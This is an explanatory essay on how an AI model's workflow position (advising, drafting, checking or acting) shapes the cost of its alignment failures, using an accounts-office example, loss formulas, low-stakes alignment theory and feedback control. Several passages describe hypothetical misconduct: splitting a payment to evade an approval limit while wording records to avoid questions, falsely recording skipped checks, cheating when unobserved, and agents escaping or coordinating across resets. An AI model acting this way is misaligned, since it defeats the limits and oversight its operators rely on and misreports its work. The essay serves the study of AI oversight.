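# How an AI model's position in a workflow changes the consequences of its misalignment

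## What is a deployment position, and what counts as an alignment failure?

Large language models, which read and produce text, now do many kinds of office and professional work, and one model often does several. A hospital can use the same model to suggest diagnoses, draft discharge letters for a doctor to sign, and check prescriptions for mistakes. A model's *deployment position* is its place in a workflow: what it receives, what it passes on, and who or what can still stop or undo the result.

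AI alignment is the effort to make AI models do what their developers and users legitimately intend. A badly aligned model does damage through the work it hands on, and what happens to that work depends on who receives it. The damage therefore depends on the model's position as well as on the model itself. This raises the questions of how much more the same failure matters in some positions than in others, and whether a model should have to meet one standard everywhere or a separate standard for each position.

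*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models that support human decisions and found 17 recurring roles. As a "second opinion", the model adds its view to a person's; as a "criteria applicator", it assesses a decision against a fixed list of factors; and as a "judge", it grades a language model's writing. The review excluded autonomous agents that bypass people, so none of its roles covers a model that does the job itself. The whole range can be sorted into four broader positions, in which a model advises, drafts, checks or acts.

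### One model in an accounts office

In a hypothetical example, a company buys packaging, cleaning and spare parts from a few hundred suppliers, who email their invoices. For each invoice, somebody has to find the matching order, confirm that the goods came, determine the correct amount and bank account, enter the payment and release it. A clerk has always done this, but the company now also has a language model. An invoice for 8,400 euros arrives from a packaging supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed its bank account. The note may be true or fraudulent.

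If the model *advises*, it reports to the clerk that the invoice matches an order and that the new account looks genuine. Before any money moves, the clerk still has to decide whether to pay, open the invoice and type in the payment.

If the model *drafts*, it prepares the payment, including the amount and account number, and puts it in a queue. The clerk then approves it or sends it back. That decision is the only step between the model's output and the transfer of money, and the clerk may spend ten minutes on it or approve the payment with one click.

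If the model *checks*, the clerk prepares the payment and the model passes or holds it. If the model holds the payment, a person looks at the invoice again. If the model passes it, the money is sent without another check. However, a wrong pass does harm only if the clerk has already made a mistake or been dishonest.

If the model *acts*, it pays the supplier without approval for that payment. Some barriers remain outside the decision: a payment limit in the banking software, the bank's fraud screening, the monthly reconciliation of accounts, and the chance of recalling a transfer. The amount these save is part of the calculation of loss.

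A position is specific to a step of the work, so one model can hold several. The company might let it pay bills under 500 euros by itself but only draft the payments for larger ones.

### Levels and stages of automation

The four positions are loosely descended from a ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Sheridan and Verplank studied how much control a computer should take of remotely steered underwater vehicles. At the lowest level of their scale, the person does everything. At higher levels, the computer offers a set of options or suggests one. At the middle levels, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, or unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

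A single scale of automation doesn't specify which part of a task the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and implementing the action. For an invoice, these are reading the amount and account off the page, matching them to the order and the delivery, deciding whom to pay and how much, and sending the transfer. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a machine can do all of the analysis without selecting any action. Later experiments on supervision examined the difference between automating analysis and automating the choice of action.

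"More automated" therefore does not always have a clear meaning. A system is more automated than another if it has a higher level of automation at the same stage, or if it reaches a later stage at the same level. But nobody can rank a system that analyses every invoice unaided against one that analyses nothing and only offers options for payment. The four positions do not form a ranking from least to most automated either.

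The scheme still shapes practice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), traces its autonomy levels back to both works. It takes the levels themselves from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names them after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

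Advising and acting fit the four stages fairly well. An advising model works at the analysis stage and may also suggest an action, while an acting model continues through to implementation. Drafting doesn't fit the stages well. It resembles the middle of the ten-level scale, where the computer proceeds if the person approves, but that level involves a single visible choice. A draft payment involves many choices, such as which order the invoice belongs to and which account is current, and the clerk sees only their result.

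Checking a draft gets harder as the draft gets longer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, contrasts narrow tools with general-purpose AI. A person using a narrow tool decides whether its output makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model does that analysis itself, so to find an error the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out. The paper concludes that organizations cannot have both the promised savings and meaningful review. That seems too strong for invoices, where the clerk can compare an account number with the supplier's file in seconds. It is closer to the truth for a twenty-page assessment of the supplier's finances.

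Checking does not fit naturally into the scheme, which grew out of supervisory control, where the machine does the work while a person plans, watches and intervenes. A checking model takes over the watching. It resembles an early-stage aid because it acquires and analyses information, but that information is about a decision someone else has already made. If the model's approval releases the payment without further review, the model also makes the final decision before the money moves.

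### Subject area and ability

A model's field of use, such as medicine or finance, affects how bad the worst outcome can be, but it does not determine the model's position in a workflow. A model that drafts appointment letters and one that sets the rate of an infusion pump are both used in medicine, but their positions differ.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without the user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers make separately from capability. In their example, the model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At the third level, the agent makes the plan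 and does the work, while the user comments and asks for changes. A simple program with access only to a calculator can also be highly autonomous, because it can run unattended all day.

In practice the two probably move together, because companies delegate more to models that perform well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. Such tests can help show whether the invoice model could pay suppliers correctly, but not whether anyone would notice if it didn't.

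### The clerk who approves everything

Suppose the model drafts 240 supplier payments a day and the company gives the clerk an hour to approve them, which is fifteen seconds each. The clerk reads carefully at first, but after finding nothing wrong for weeks, ends up approving everything without checking. The model's *nominal position*, the one on paper, is still draft, but its *effective position*, which takes into account how people rely on it, is act, because whatever it drafts gets paid.

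A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened, since the drafts the clerk approved may all have been right. The effective position depends on what would happen to a wrong draft, and the company can learn that only by planting one or waiting for one to appear.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic infers that many users approve the prompts by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The contrast with plans is better evidence of reflexive approval than the 97% alone, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. If the inference is right, the same person can review plans but approve commands without checking them.

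An approval can stop reflecting real review for several reasons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop attending to what they approve. A separate cause is volume, for which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. This is likely when output is easy to increase and reviewing staff grow slowly. The clerk with fifteen seconds per payment is past that point, however conscientious they are.

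*Automation bias* is people's tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook what it misses, when other evidence should make them doubt it. It can appear even when the clerk is fresh and has plenty of time. For example, the clerk might pay the new account because the model marked it as genuine, even though a letter in the file gives a different number. The clerk might also see the same invoice number twice in a week and let it go because the model raised no warning. Relying on the model counts as automation bias only when the clerk has some other reason for doubt.

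Positions can also drift in the other direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human validation in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, control returns to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action is taken. If the clerk had to enter the account number from the supplier's file before a payment could go out, blind approval would be harder, and the drafting model's position would be closer to an adviser's. A checking model's position can drift too. A clerk who knows that the model looks at every payment may prepare them less carefully, leaving the model as the only control.

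### Alignment failure

An *alignment failure* is behaviour that departs from what the developers or users legitimately intend because of what the model aims at or favours, rather than because it lacks the ability. "Aims at" and "favours" describe tendencies the model acquired in training, whether or not it has an inner life.

If a model processing a smudged invoice misreads a 1 in the account number as a 7, that is incompetence. It is an alignment failure if the model can detect that the digit is illegible but fills in a likely one anyway because its training rewarded completing payments over raising queries. Both errors may produce the same wrong account number. One way to distinguish them is to ask the same model only to copy out the number and mark any doubtful digits. If it marks the smudged digit, it was able to detect the problem. The test is imperfect, since changing the question can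 also make the task easier.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines "misalignment" more narrowly, as cases in which the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It classes harm that the AI causes without realising it as "mistakes", and acknowledges that its definition covers only a subset of what the literature has discussed under alignment. Under this definition, a model that always gives suppliers the benefit of the doubt, but shows no sign of knowing that it does so, would only be making mistakes. The wider definition is more useful here because there is no reason to expect clearer scans or a more capable model to fix a preference, though they should fix a reading error.

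Alignment failures come in three kinds. With a *steady slant*, the model errs in the same direction whenever a similar case comes up, such as by settling every disputed charge in the supplier's favour. An *occasional lapse* is rare and follows no such pattern. For example, the model nearly always confirms delivery, but once in several hundred invoices it skips the step and records it as done. *Deliberate misconduct* means the model has registered the rule or the right answer and works against it. It might split the 8,400 euros into two payments to stay under an approval limit, and word the record so that nobody asks why.

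The difference between a slant and a lapse can be measured. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where all of the error is bias, to 1, where all of it is variance.

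Two hypothetical models repeatedly receive the same 30 duplicate invoices and should hold all of them. The first always pays the three from one favoured supplier and holds the rest. The second pays each invoice with a probability of 0.1. An auditor who counts wrong payments would find the same average for both, three per round. If a wrong payment scores 1 and a correct hold scores 0, the first model has a total squared bias of 3 and no variance under squared error, so its incoherence is 0. For the second, each invoice contributes 0.1² = 0.01 of squared bias and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of variance. Over 30 invoices, the squared bias is 0.3 and the variance is 2.7, so the incoherence is 2.7 / (0.3 + 2.7) = 0.9.

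Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, which suggests that long tasks will produce more lapses relative to slants. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The evidence is tentative because the models date from 2025 and much of the testing used knowledge questions and programming tasks, where "bias" includes plain wrong answers. The results therefore describe errors in general, including those caused by incompetence.

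This measure does not identify deliberate misconduct. If a model cheats only on large sums when no one keeps a log, thirty runs of an ordinary invoice would show nothing wrong. If the sample happened to include a few cases where the model does cheat, the misconduct could be mistaken for a slant, since the model would do the same thing on them every time. To recognise misconduct, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the model behaving differently when it has reason to believe nobody is looking.

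## Why can the same failure cost more in one position than in another?

A wrong payment costs the company nothing if the clerk catches it before the money leaves, and little if the bank recalls it the next day. The yearly cost of a model's alignment failures therefore depends on what happens after each failure as well as on how many there are. For a model that advises, drafts or acts, the expected loss is

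loss = N × p × f × (1 − r) × s

N is the number of cases in a year. The *failure rate*, p, is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, whether or not anyone catches it. The *escape share*, f, is the fraction of those failures that people or safeguards later in the workflow do not stop. The *reversal share*, r, is the fraction of escaped failures that somebody undoes before they cause lasting loss, so 1 − r is the fraction that remains. s is the average loss per remaining failure.

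A checking model needs a slightly different formula, because it does harm only when there is a fault for it to miss:

loss = N × u × m × (1 − r) × s

Here u is the share of cases that already contain a fault when they reach the model, and m is the chance that the model passes a faulty case.

The closest published match is *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), which multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that it causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. The middle term combines escape (f) and reversal (r). Separating them is useful because the company lowers f by slowing the approval queue but raises r by speeding up the recall procedure. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for assessing AI agents, also rates separately whether someone can halt an action before it takes effect and whether anyone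 can restore the earlier state afterwards. It gives full credit for oversight to any action that requires confirmation, which overrates the oversight of a clerk who approves 240 payments in an hour.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses only two factors, the chance that an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violation is. A tester can estimate both from the agent's behaviour alone. But f and r depend on the clerk, the bank and the accounting calendar, so a model has no single level of risk to measure. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for regulators, likewise states that the risk can change with the deployment conditions.

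Real figures for f and r are scarce. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closest, with a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures don't measure f and r directly, because a person in the loop may still miss the failure, and a reversible action stays in place if nobody notices that it was wrong. Claude also classified the actions, without access to any later review in customers' own systems. f may rise with task difficulty, since people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

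### One model in four positions

Suppose the company handles 100,000 invoices a year, about 400 per working day. All the numbers here are invented. The model fails on one invoice in a thousand (p = 0.001), or 100 a year. Each failure that nobody stops or undoes costs 5,000 euros.

Suppose the model advises a clerk, who rejects half of the bad advice, and the company recovers half of the wrong payments. Fifty wrong payments go out, 25 are never recovered, and the company loses 125,000 euros a year.

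If the model drafts the payment, the clerk starts from a completed draft and may catch fewer failures. With f = 0.7 and the same reversal share, 70 wrong payments go out and 35 are never reversed, losing 175,000 euros.

If the model acts, nobody approves the payment. If the bank's fraud screening also stops none of the failures, f = 1. The reversal share probably falls too, because no person has looked at the invoice and the mistake may not be noticed until the monthly reconciliation, by which time a fraudster has had time to empty the account. With r = 0.2, 80 of the 100 wrong payments stay lost, and the company loses 400,000 euros.

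If the model checks payments, the faults are in the payments the clerk prepares. Suppose two in a thousand are faulty, or 200 a year. If the model misses one fault in a thousand, an average of 0.2 faults a year get through. Half of these can be reversed, so the expected loss is 500 euros a year. But the model may share the blind spots that caused the faults, for instance because the clerk prepared the payments with help from the same model. If it misses half of the faults, 100 get through, 50 can't be reversed, and the loss is 250,000 euros a year.

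| Position | Failures or faults a year | Share that gets through | Share reversed | Yearly loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 125,000 |
| Draft | 100 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 175,000 |
| Act | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 400,000 |
| Check, separate blind spots | 200 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Check, shared blind spots | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250,000 |

The ranking of positions by danger is not fixed. With these settings, the checker's loss is 500,000 × m, so it exceeds the loss from advising when m passes 0.25, from drafting when m passes 0.35, and from acting when m passes 0.8.

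Doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, so a factor's importance depends on how far it can realistically move. For the checker, the factor that varies most is m, which is 500 times larger in one case than in the other. For the adviser, it is f. A sceptical clerk who follows one bad recommendation in ten reduces the loss to 25,000 euros, while one who follows them all raises it to 250,000. Drafting has the same range of f, but f starts nearer the top, so careful review can reduce the loss by more than careless approval can increase it. When the model acts, f is already at its maximum, so the company has to work on r or s. If suppliers confirmed every receipt within a day and r rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to 50,000 euros. A payment limit of 500 euros would cap it at 40,000 euros.

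The company can't choose between the positions from these figures alone. The adviser's 125,000 euros excludes mistakes the clerk makes without the model's help, while the checker's loss comes entirely from faults that were already there. With no checker, the 200 faults would cost 500,000 euros, so even the checker with shared blind spots halves the loss. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. It measures additional harm against a stated alternative, which would avoid this confusion. The formula also ignores the cost of false alarms, so a checker that held every invoice would have m = 0 even though no supplier would be paid.

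### What an average leaves out

The example keeps p the same in every position. Srivastava and Sah similarly assume that the chance of failure does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava later dropped that assumption and made every factor conditional on the whole configured system, meaning the model and its prompts, tools, permissions and controls. This is safer because there is evidence that models misbehave at different rates in different positions.

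Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors are connected. Suppose half of the adviser's 100 failures involve invoices of 1,000 euros and half involve invoices of 9,000, so the average is still 5,000. If the clerk checks large sums more carefully and misses 10% of the large failures but 90% of the small ones, f is still 0.5 overall, but the loss is 45,000 euros rather than 125,000. If the clerk instead misses 90% of the large failures and 10% of the small ones, the loss is 205,000. There is no reason to expect a steady slant in a model to favour either pattern. Deliberate misconduct would tend towards the more expensive one, because a model working against the rules does best where it expects nobody to look. The value of s should therefore be the average loss among failures that are missed and not reversed, which may be far from the average invoice.

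Safeguards can be connected in the same way. Chemical engineers multiply the failure probabilities of successive safeguards in a method called layer of protection analysis, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set out in a 2001 book. They count only safeguards that work independently. If the clerk and the bank both trust the supplier's letterhead, a forged letterhead gets past both.

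An expected loss of 400,000 euros a year could mean 80 scattered mistakes every year, or nine years without losses and a tenth in which one new type of fraud succeeds 800 times and costs 4 million. A company with a million euros in reserve would survive the first case but go bankrupt in the second. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends this concern to many companies at once. It adapts the formula banks use for bad loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (how far the harm spreads). When many agents share one underlying model, their failures can happen at the same time, so adding more agents does not average the risk away.

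Nagaraj and Lee also prove that neither detection nor reversal can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. For reversal, this is true by definition, since r = 0 when nothing can undo the harm. For detection, the proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fits an acting model well, but not a drafting model, because the clerk reviews each transfer before it happens. If the clerk approves everything, the assumption holds for the drafting model too.

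### Low-stakes alignment

A model's average behaviour is a good enough guide when no single failure can do much damage. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model.

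In the formal version, the model makes T decisions. ρ is the largest difference in expected utility between two possible outputs for any one decision, assuming that the model behaves as intended afterwards. k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal is for the model's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). Since this bound grows with the square root of T, four times as many decisions allow only twice the shortfall, and the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

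A central worry in alignment research is that a model may behave well on the inputs it saw in training and badly on new ones. This matters much less when each mistake is small and the model is retrained promptly. Suppose a model approves small payments, and fraudsters invent a kind of fake invoice that was not in its training data. The model pays some of them, but the company soon finds out, adds them to the data and retrains. The total loss is small, and nobody had to anticipate the fraud. The company still needs a good training objective, because retraining helps only if it can tell which payments were wrong.

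Christiano argues for the bound by replacing an aligned model's decisions with the actual model's, one at a time. Each decision's utility is calculated as if all later decisions were aligned, so the total shortfall is the sum of the losses from each decision. In online learning, where a learner acts, sees the result and updates, this sum is called *regret*. When the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped, the standard training method of gradient descent keeps regret over T decisions to the order of √T.

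In the invoice example, k strongly affects how soon the bound becomes informative. The worst possible shortfall is ρT, so, ignoring the constant, the bound is informative only when k√T is less than T, which means T must be greater than k². With overnight retraining, k is 400 and this takes 160,000 invoices, or about a year and a half. With monthly retraining, k is about 8,000 and it takes 64 million invoices, or 640 years. These waits are long partly because the bound is loose. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives a rate of √(kT) for convex losses with a constant delay, which is informative once T is greater than k. That takes a day with overnight retraining and a month with monthly retraining.

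A model's position changes both ρ and the delay before correction. Because ρ assumes good behaviour afterwards, it already reflects any chance to stop or repair the damage. It is therefore small for an adviser whose clerk reads the invoice and for an acting model with a low payment limit, but large for a model that can change every supplier's bank details at once. The delay depends on how soon the company learns that an output was wrong. A drafting model gets a correction whenever the clerk rejects a payment, while an acting model may get none until the month's accounts. If a checker misses a fault, nobody hears about it until a supplier complains.

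*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that does AI research inside a company. One copy advises the developers and cannot run code. Another works as an agent in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then hands over a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The argument that training made the model mostly honest is likely to be the same for both copies, but each needs its own argument that the model's remaining errors are tolerable. For the adviser, that argument has to cover persuasion, misleading advice and overreliance, and for the agent, false papers, malicious code and escape. A further argument must show that using the two copies together adds no risk.

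For the agent, Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions, Z, would cause an unacceptable outcome, and whether the agent could take that many before the reset. They assume that any errors are the most harmful ones available. As a rough illustration, suppose that three bad actions are enough to hide a fraud in the invoice system and that one action in a thousand is bad. The chance of three or more bad actions is about 0.8% over a day of 400 actions, but about 99% over a month of 8,000 actions without a reset. The calculation treats the errors as independent, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if the agent can coordinate across resets.

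A version of Christiano's bound for an imperfect training signal is O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of mistakes that remain after training. The second term grows in proportion to T, and further retraining does not reduce it. If ρ is 5,000 euros and ε′ is one in a thousand, the second term is 500,000 euros over a year of invoices, the same as N × p × s in the loss formula before anyone stops or reverses anything. Retraining can therefore correct for new kinds of invoice, but not for a bias that the training signal shares. If the clerk who marks the model's work also gives suppliers the benefit of the doubt, the model will continue to do so.

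### An assumption about the world or about the model

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised Christiano's post for a newsletter, liked the assumption of low stakes as a way to set aside the problem of changing inputs, but doubted that it divided up the overall problem especially cleanly. In the comments, Shah suggested that one could equally well assume that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano replied that it was unclear what this meant, since several reward functions can agree on every training example and differ on a new input. Shah had in mind a reward function that covers every possible state of the world, so that only one answer is right. He also thought that assuming low stakes already ruled out many problems, such as an AI system taking over its own training.

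Shah agreed that the low-stakes version was better, but his reason was that the reward function only has to be good enough on the cases the model trains on. Christiano's main reason was that low stakes is a fact about the problem people face. If researchers instead assume that some part of their algorithm works, they tend to push all the difficulty into that part. Christiano conceded that the separation is imperfect, because the utilities in the definition depend on how people train the model. Shah then rewrote the published opinion to give this point more weight.

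Their disagreement was about how to organise research, but the distinction is useful to a company too. An accounts department cannot align a model, but it can lower the stakes by setting a payment limit, requiring an approval or reconciling the accounts daily. In doing so, it chooses the model's position in the workflow, and it must also make sure that position holds in practice.

### Where the argument stops

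The first gap, which Christiano states, is that the regret bound is proved only for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, arguing that imperfect training holds back aligned and misaligned models alike, and that the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. A commenter objected that the company's real alternative may be the human clerk, who could be better than any model it can train. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, had already shown that a different algorithm achieves the best possible rate without convexity. But the algorithm needs a subroutine that solves the optimisation problem on past data, and nobody can guarantee such a solution for a large neural network.

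The assumption can also be false. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano describes a system that works well but, once in a quadrillion decisions, starts killing people. No average over ordinary decisions would reveal it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most guarantees of this kind assume every mistake is recoverable. When some mistakes are not, the overall chance of avoiding disaster is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each decision. The average harm per decision can therefore approach zero even if the total chance of ruin does not. For example, if a company makes 100,000 payments in a year and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining it, its chance of surviving the year is about 37%.

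Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They prove that in general the learner must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if it can learn how the mentor decides, and those decisions carry over between similar cases, the rate of asking and the added risk can both fall towards zero. In the accounts office, this would mean that the model pays familiar invoices itself and passes unfamiliar ones to the clerk, so its position would vary from case to case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that adding up the losses can also measure total irreversible damage, instead of the chance of a single catastrophe.

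Harm can also build up from decisions that are each harmless. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover imagines a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, none of which does any damage alone, and is unsure whether to call this low-stakes. It seems to be high-stakes under the formal definition, because once 99 preconditions are in place, the last action determines whether the catastrophe happens, so ρ is as large as the catastrophe. Someone who looked only at the first 99 actions would wrongly judge the stakes to be low.

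Christiano's own example has no such final step. In it, the world has so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, but it could still go badly wrong if people cannot understand the pieces. In the interview with Filan, he compares this to a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who cannot find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable.

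A mild version could happen in the accounts office. Suppose 10,000 invoices a year contain a disputed charge of 40 euros, and the model settles every one in the supplier's favour. The total is 400,000 euros, as much as the acting model lost through its 80 wrong payments, but no single settlement is worth an investigation. Once suppliers notice that the company never contests a charge, they may add more. Retraining would not correct this if the clerk reviewed the settlements one at a time and marked each as reasonable.

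## What do feedback loops show about errors in doing and errors in checking?

If the clerk who marks the model's work shares its bias, retraining on those marks cannot correct it. In control engineering, a *feedback loop* uses a measurement of a system's output to help determine what the system does next. A fault in that measurement can therefore do more damage than a fault in producing the output.

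A room thermostat is a familiar example of a feedback loop. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Most thermostats switch the heating fully on or off, but the mathematics is easier for one that varies the heat in proportion to the gap between the temperature and the setting.

### A heater and a thermometer

Suppose it is 0°C outside. The thermometer produces 0.1 volts per degree of room temperature. The dial sets a target voltage, so 2 volts corresponds to 20 degrees. The heater would warm the room by 1,000 degrees for each volt of difference between the two voltages, but in practice the difference stays tiny.

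Call the target r and the room temperature y. A component's *gain* is its output per unit of input. The heater's gain is A = 1,000 and the thermometer's is β = 0.1. The heater receives r − βy, so

y = A(r − βy)

Collecting the terms in y gives y(1 + Aβ) = Ar. The *closed-loop gain*, G, is therefore

G = y / r = A / (1 + Aβ)

Here G is 1,000 / 101, or 9.90, and the room settles at 19.8 degrees instead of 20 because a small gap has to remain to keep the heater on. When Aβ is much larger than 1, G is close to 1/β, so the temperature hardly depends on the heater's gain.

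The relative sensitivity of G to a component is the percentage change in G for each 1% change in that component, when the change is small. Differentiating gives

sensitivity to A = 1 / (1 + Aβ)

sensitivity to β = −Aβ / (1 + Aβ)

The system's sensitivity is about 0.01 to the heater and −0.99 to the thermometer. Ignoring the minus sign, the two always add up to 1, so strengthening the feedback makes the system depend less on the heater and more on the thermometer.

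If the heater loses 10% of its gain, G falls to 900 / 91, or 9.89, and the room cools by 0.02 degrees, about 0.1%. If the thermometer loses 10% of its gain, G rises to 1,000 / 91, or 10.99, and the room warms to 22 degrees, an increase of 11%. (The sensitivity formula predicts 9.9%, but 10% is too large a change for it to be exact.)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties and Modeling of Feedback Systems* uses the same two gains for an amplifier. When the amplifier's gain, A, falls from 1,000 to 100, the overall gain only drops from 9.9 to 9.1. To get this stability, the designer has to use an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 to build a system with a gain of 10. Engineers accept this loss of gain because amplifying parts change with age, while the measuring part can often be built from simple components with stable, precisely known values. In the Stanford lecture notes *Feedback*, Boyd warns that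 the feedback components must be accurate and reliable.

The loop is therefore useful when checking is easier to do reliably than the work itself. This is true of comparing an account number with the supplier's file, but less clearly true of judging whether a disputed charge is fair, where the checker faces much the same problem as the drafter.

Adding a measurement also creates a new source of error. In *Feedback control systems*, Boyd describes an electric heater meant to bring a metal plate to 150°F. If the surroundings are 5°F colder than the designer assumed, the plate ends up 5°F too cold without a sensor but only 0.45°F too cold with one. But if the sensor reads 5°F too high, then by the same formulas the plate ends up about 4.5°F too cold, an error that a heater without a sensor would not have. Åström (2020) notes in *Feedback Fundamentals* that feedback can make good systems from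 bad components but also feeds measurement noise into the system.

### The drafter and the checker

Suppose the model drafts supplier payments, and a checker compares each draft with the order, the delivery note and the supplier's file. If a draft doesn't match these records, the checker sends it back with the correction, and this repeats until everything matches. The model is like the heater, and the checker is like the thermometer.

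If the drafter gets worse, the checker returns more drafts and the work takes longer, but the payments that go out hardly change. If the checker misreads the supplier's account number, it returns every draft that has the right number until the drafter puts in the wrong one. A better drafter would not help, because the checker would return its accurate drafts too. When checking is this strict, the accuracy of the payments depends much more on the checker than on the drafter.

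The loop also needs a correct target. Feedback in an amplifier does not reduce noise that enters with the input, relative to that input. Similarly, if the purchasing department typed the wrong price into the order, the drafter and the checker both work from that price, and the company pays it.

Returning work to the drafter helps only if the drafter can improve it. Feedback does not help an amplifier that is already at its maximum output. Similarly, a model that cannot read a smudged invoice will still be unable to read it when the work is returned.

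### Yes-or-no checks, samples and delays

Many office checks only pass or hold a payment, without giving the size or direction of the error. The share of payments that are faulty and get through is then the drafter's fault rate times the checker's miss rate, as in the loss formula for a checking model. The same percentage change in either rate therefore has the same effect on that share, without the strong asymmetry seen in the thermostat.

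Some of it returns if the company uses the rejections to retrain the drafter, because after enough rounds most of the remaining faults are ones the checker misses.

Checking only a sample of payments works better against a consistent bias than against occasional errors. Suppose a reviewer examines 5% of the year's 100,000 invoices. If the model settles all 10,000 disputed charges in the supplier's favour, about 500 of these appear in the sample. A reviewer who recognises the pattern can correct the instruction for every later case. But if the model skips a delivery check on 100 scattered invoices, the sample contains about five of them, and correcting those five leaves the other 95 in place.

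Delay can make correction harmful. Signals take time to travel around a loop, so a loop with high gain tends to overcorrect, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. If the overcorrection is larger than the original error, the system becomes unstable.

Suppose the model's settlements are on average 10 euros too generous, and each week a manager adjusts its instructions by the full error in the latest report. If the report is up to date, one adjustment removes the error. If the report is a week late, the manager corrects the same error twice. The average error is then 10 euros in each of the first two weeks, 0 in the third, −10 in the next two, 0 in the sixth and 10 again in the seventh, and it keeps swinging between 10 and −10. If the manager corrects only a quarter of the reported error each time, the error shrinks to 7.5 euros in the third week, 5 in the fourth and under 2 in the sixth. A manager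 who gets late reports should therefore make smaller corrections, although these leave the original error in place for longer.

Correction must also come before the damage is final. Feedback changes only later outputs, so a payment that nobody can recall has to be checked before release. Monthly reconciliation is fast enough for an overcharge that the supplier will credit to the next bill, but after a fraud it can only improve the acting model's later payments.

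### Accidents without a broken part

These formulas need quantities, but much of the control in an office consists of instructions, permissions and reports. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) that keeps the feedback loop but does not require calculation. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole organisation, acts on a process and uses feedback to keep it within safe limits. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which is possible even if every component meets its specification.

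*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs signalled when it had landed, so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Extending the legs produced a false signal, which was expected but not mentioned in the software requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Better engines would not have saved the spacecraft, because the fault was in how it measured whether it had landed.

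A safeguard can also cause harm by blocking a needed action. When a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches that detect weight on the wheels from activating. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

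### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

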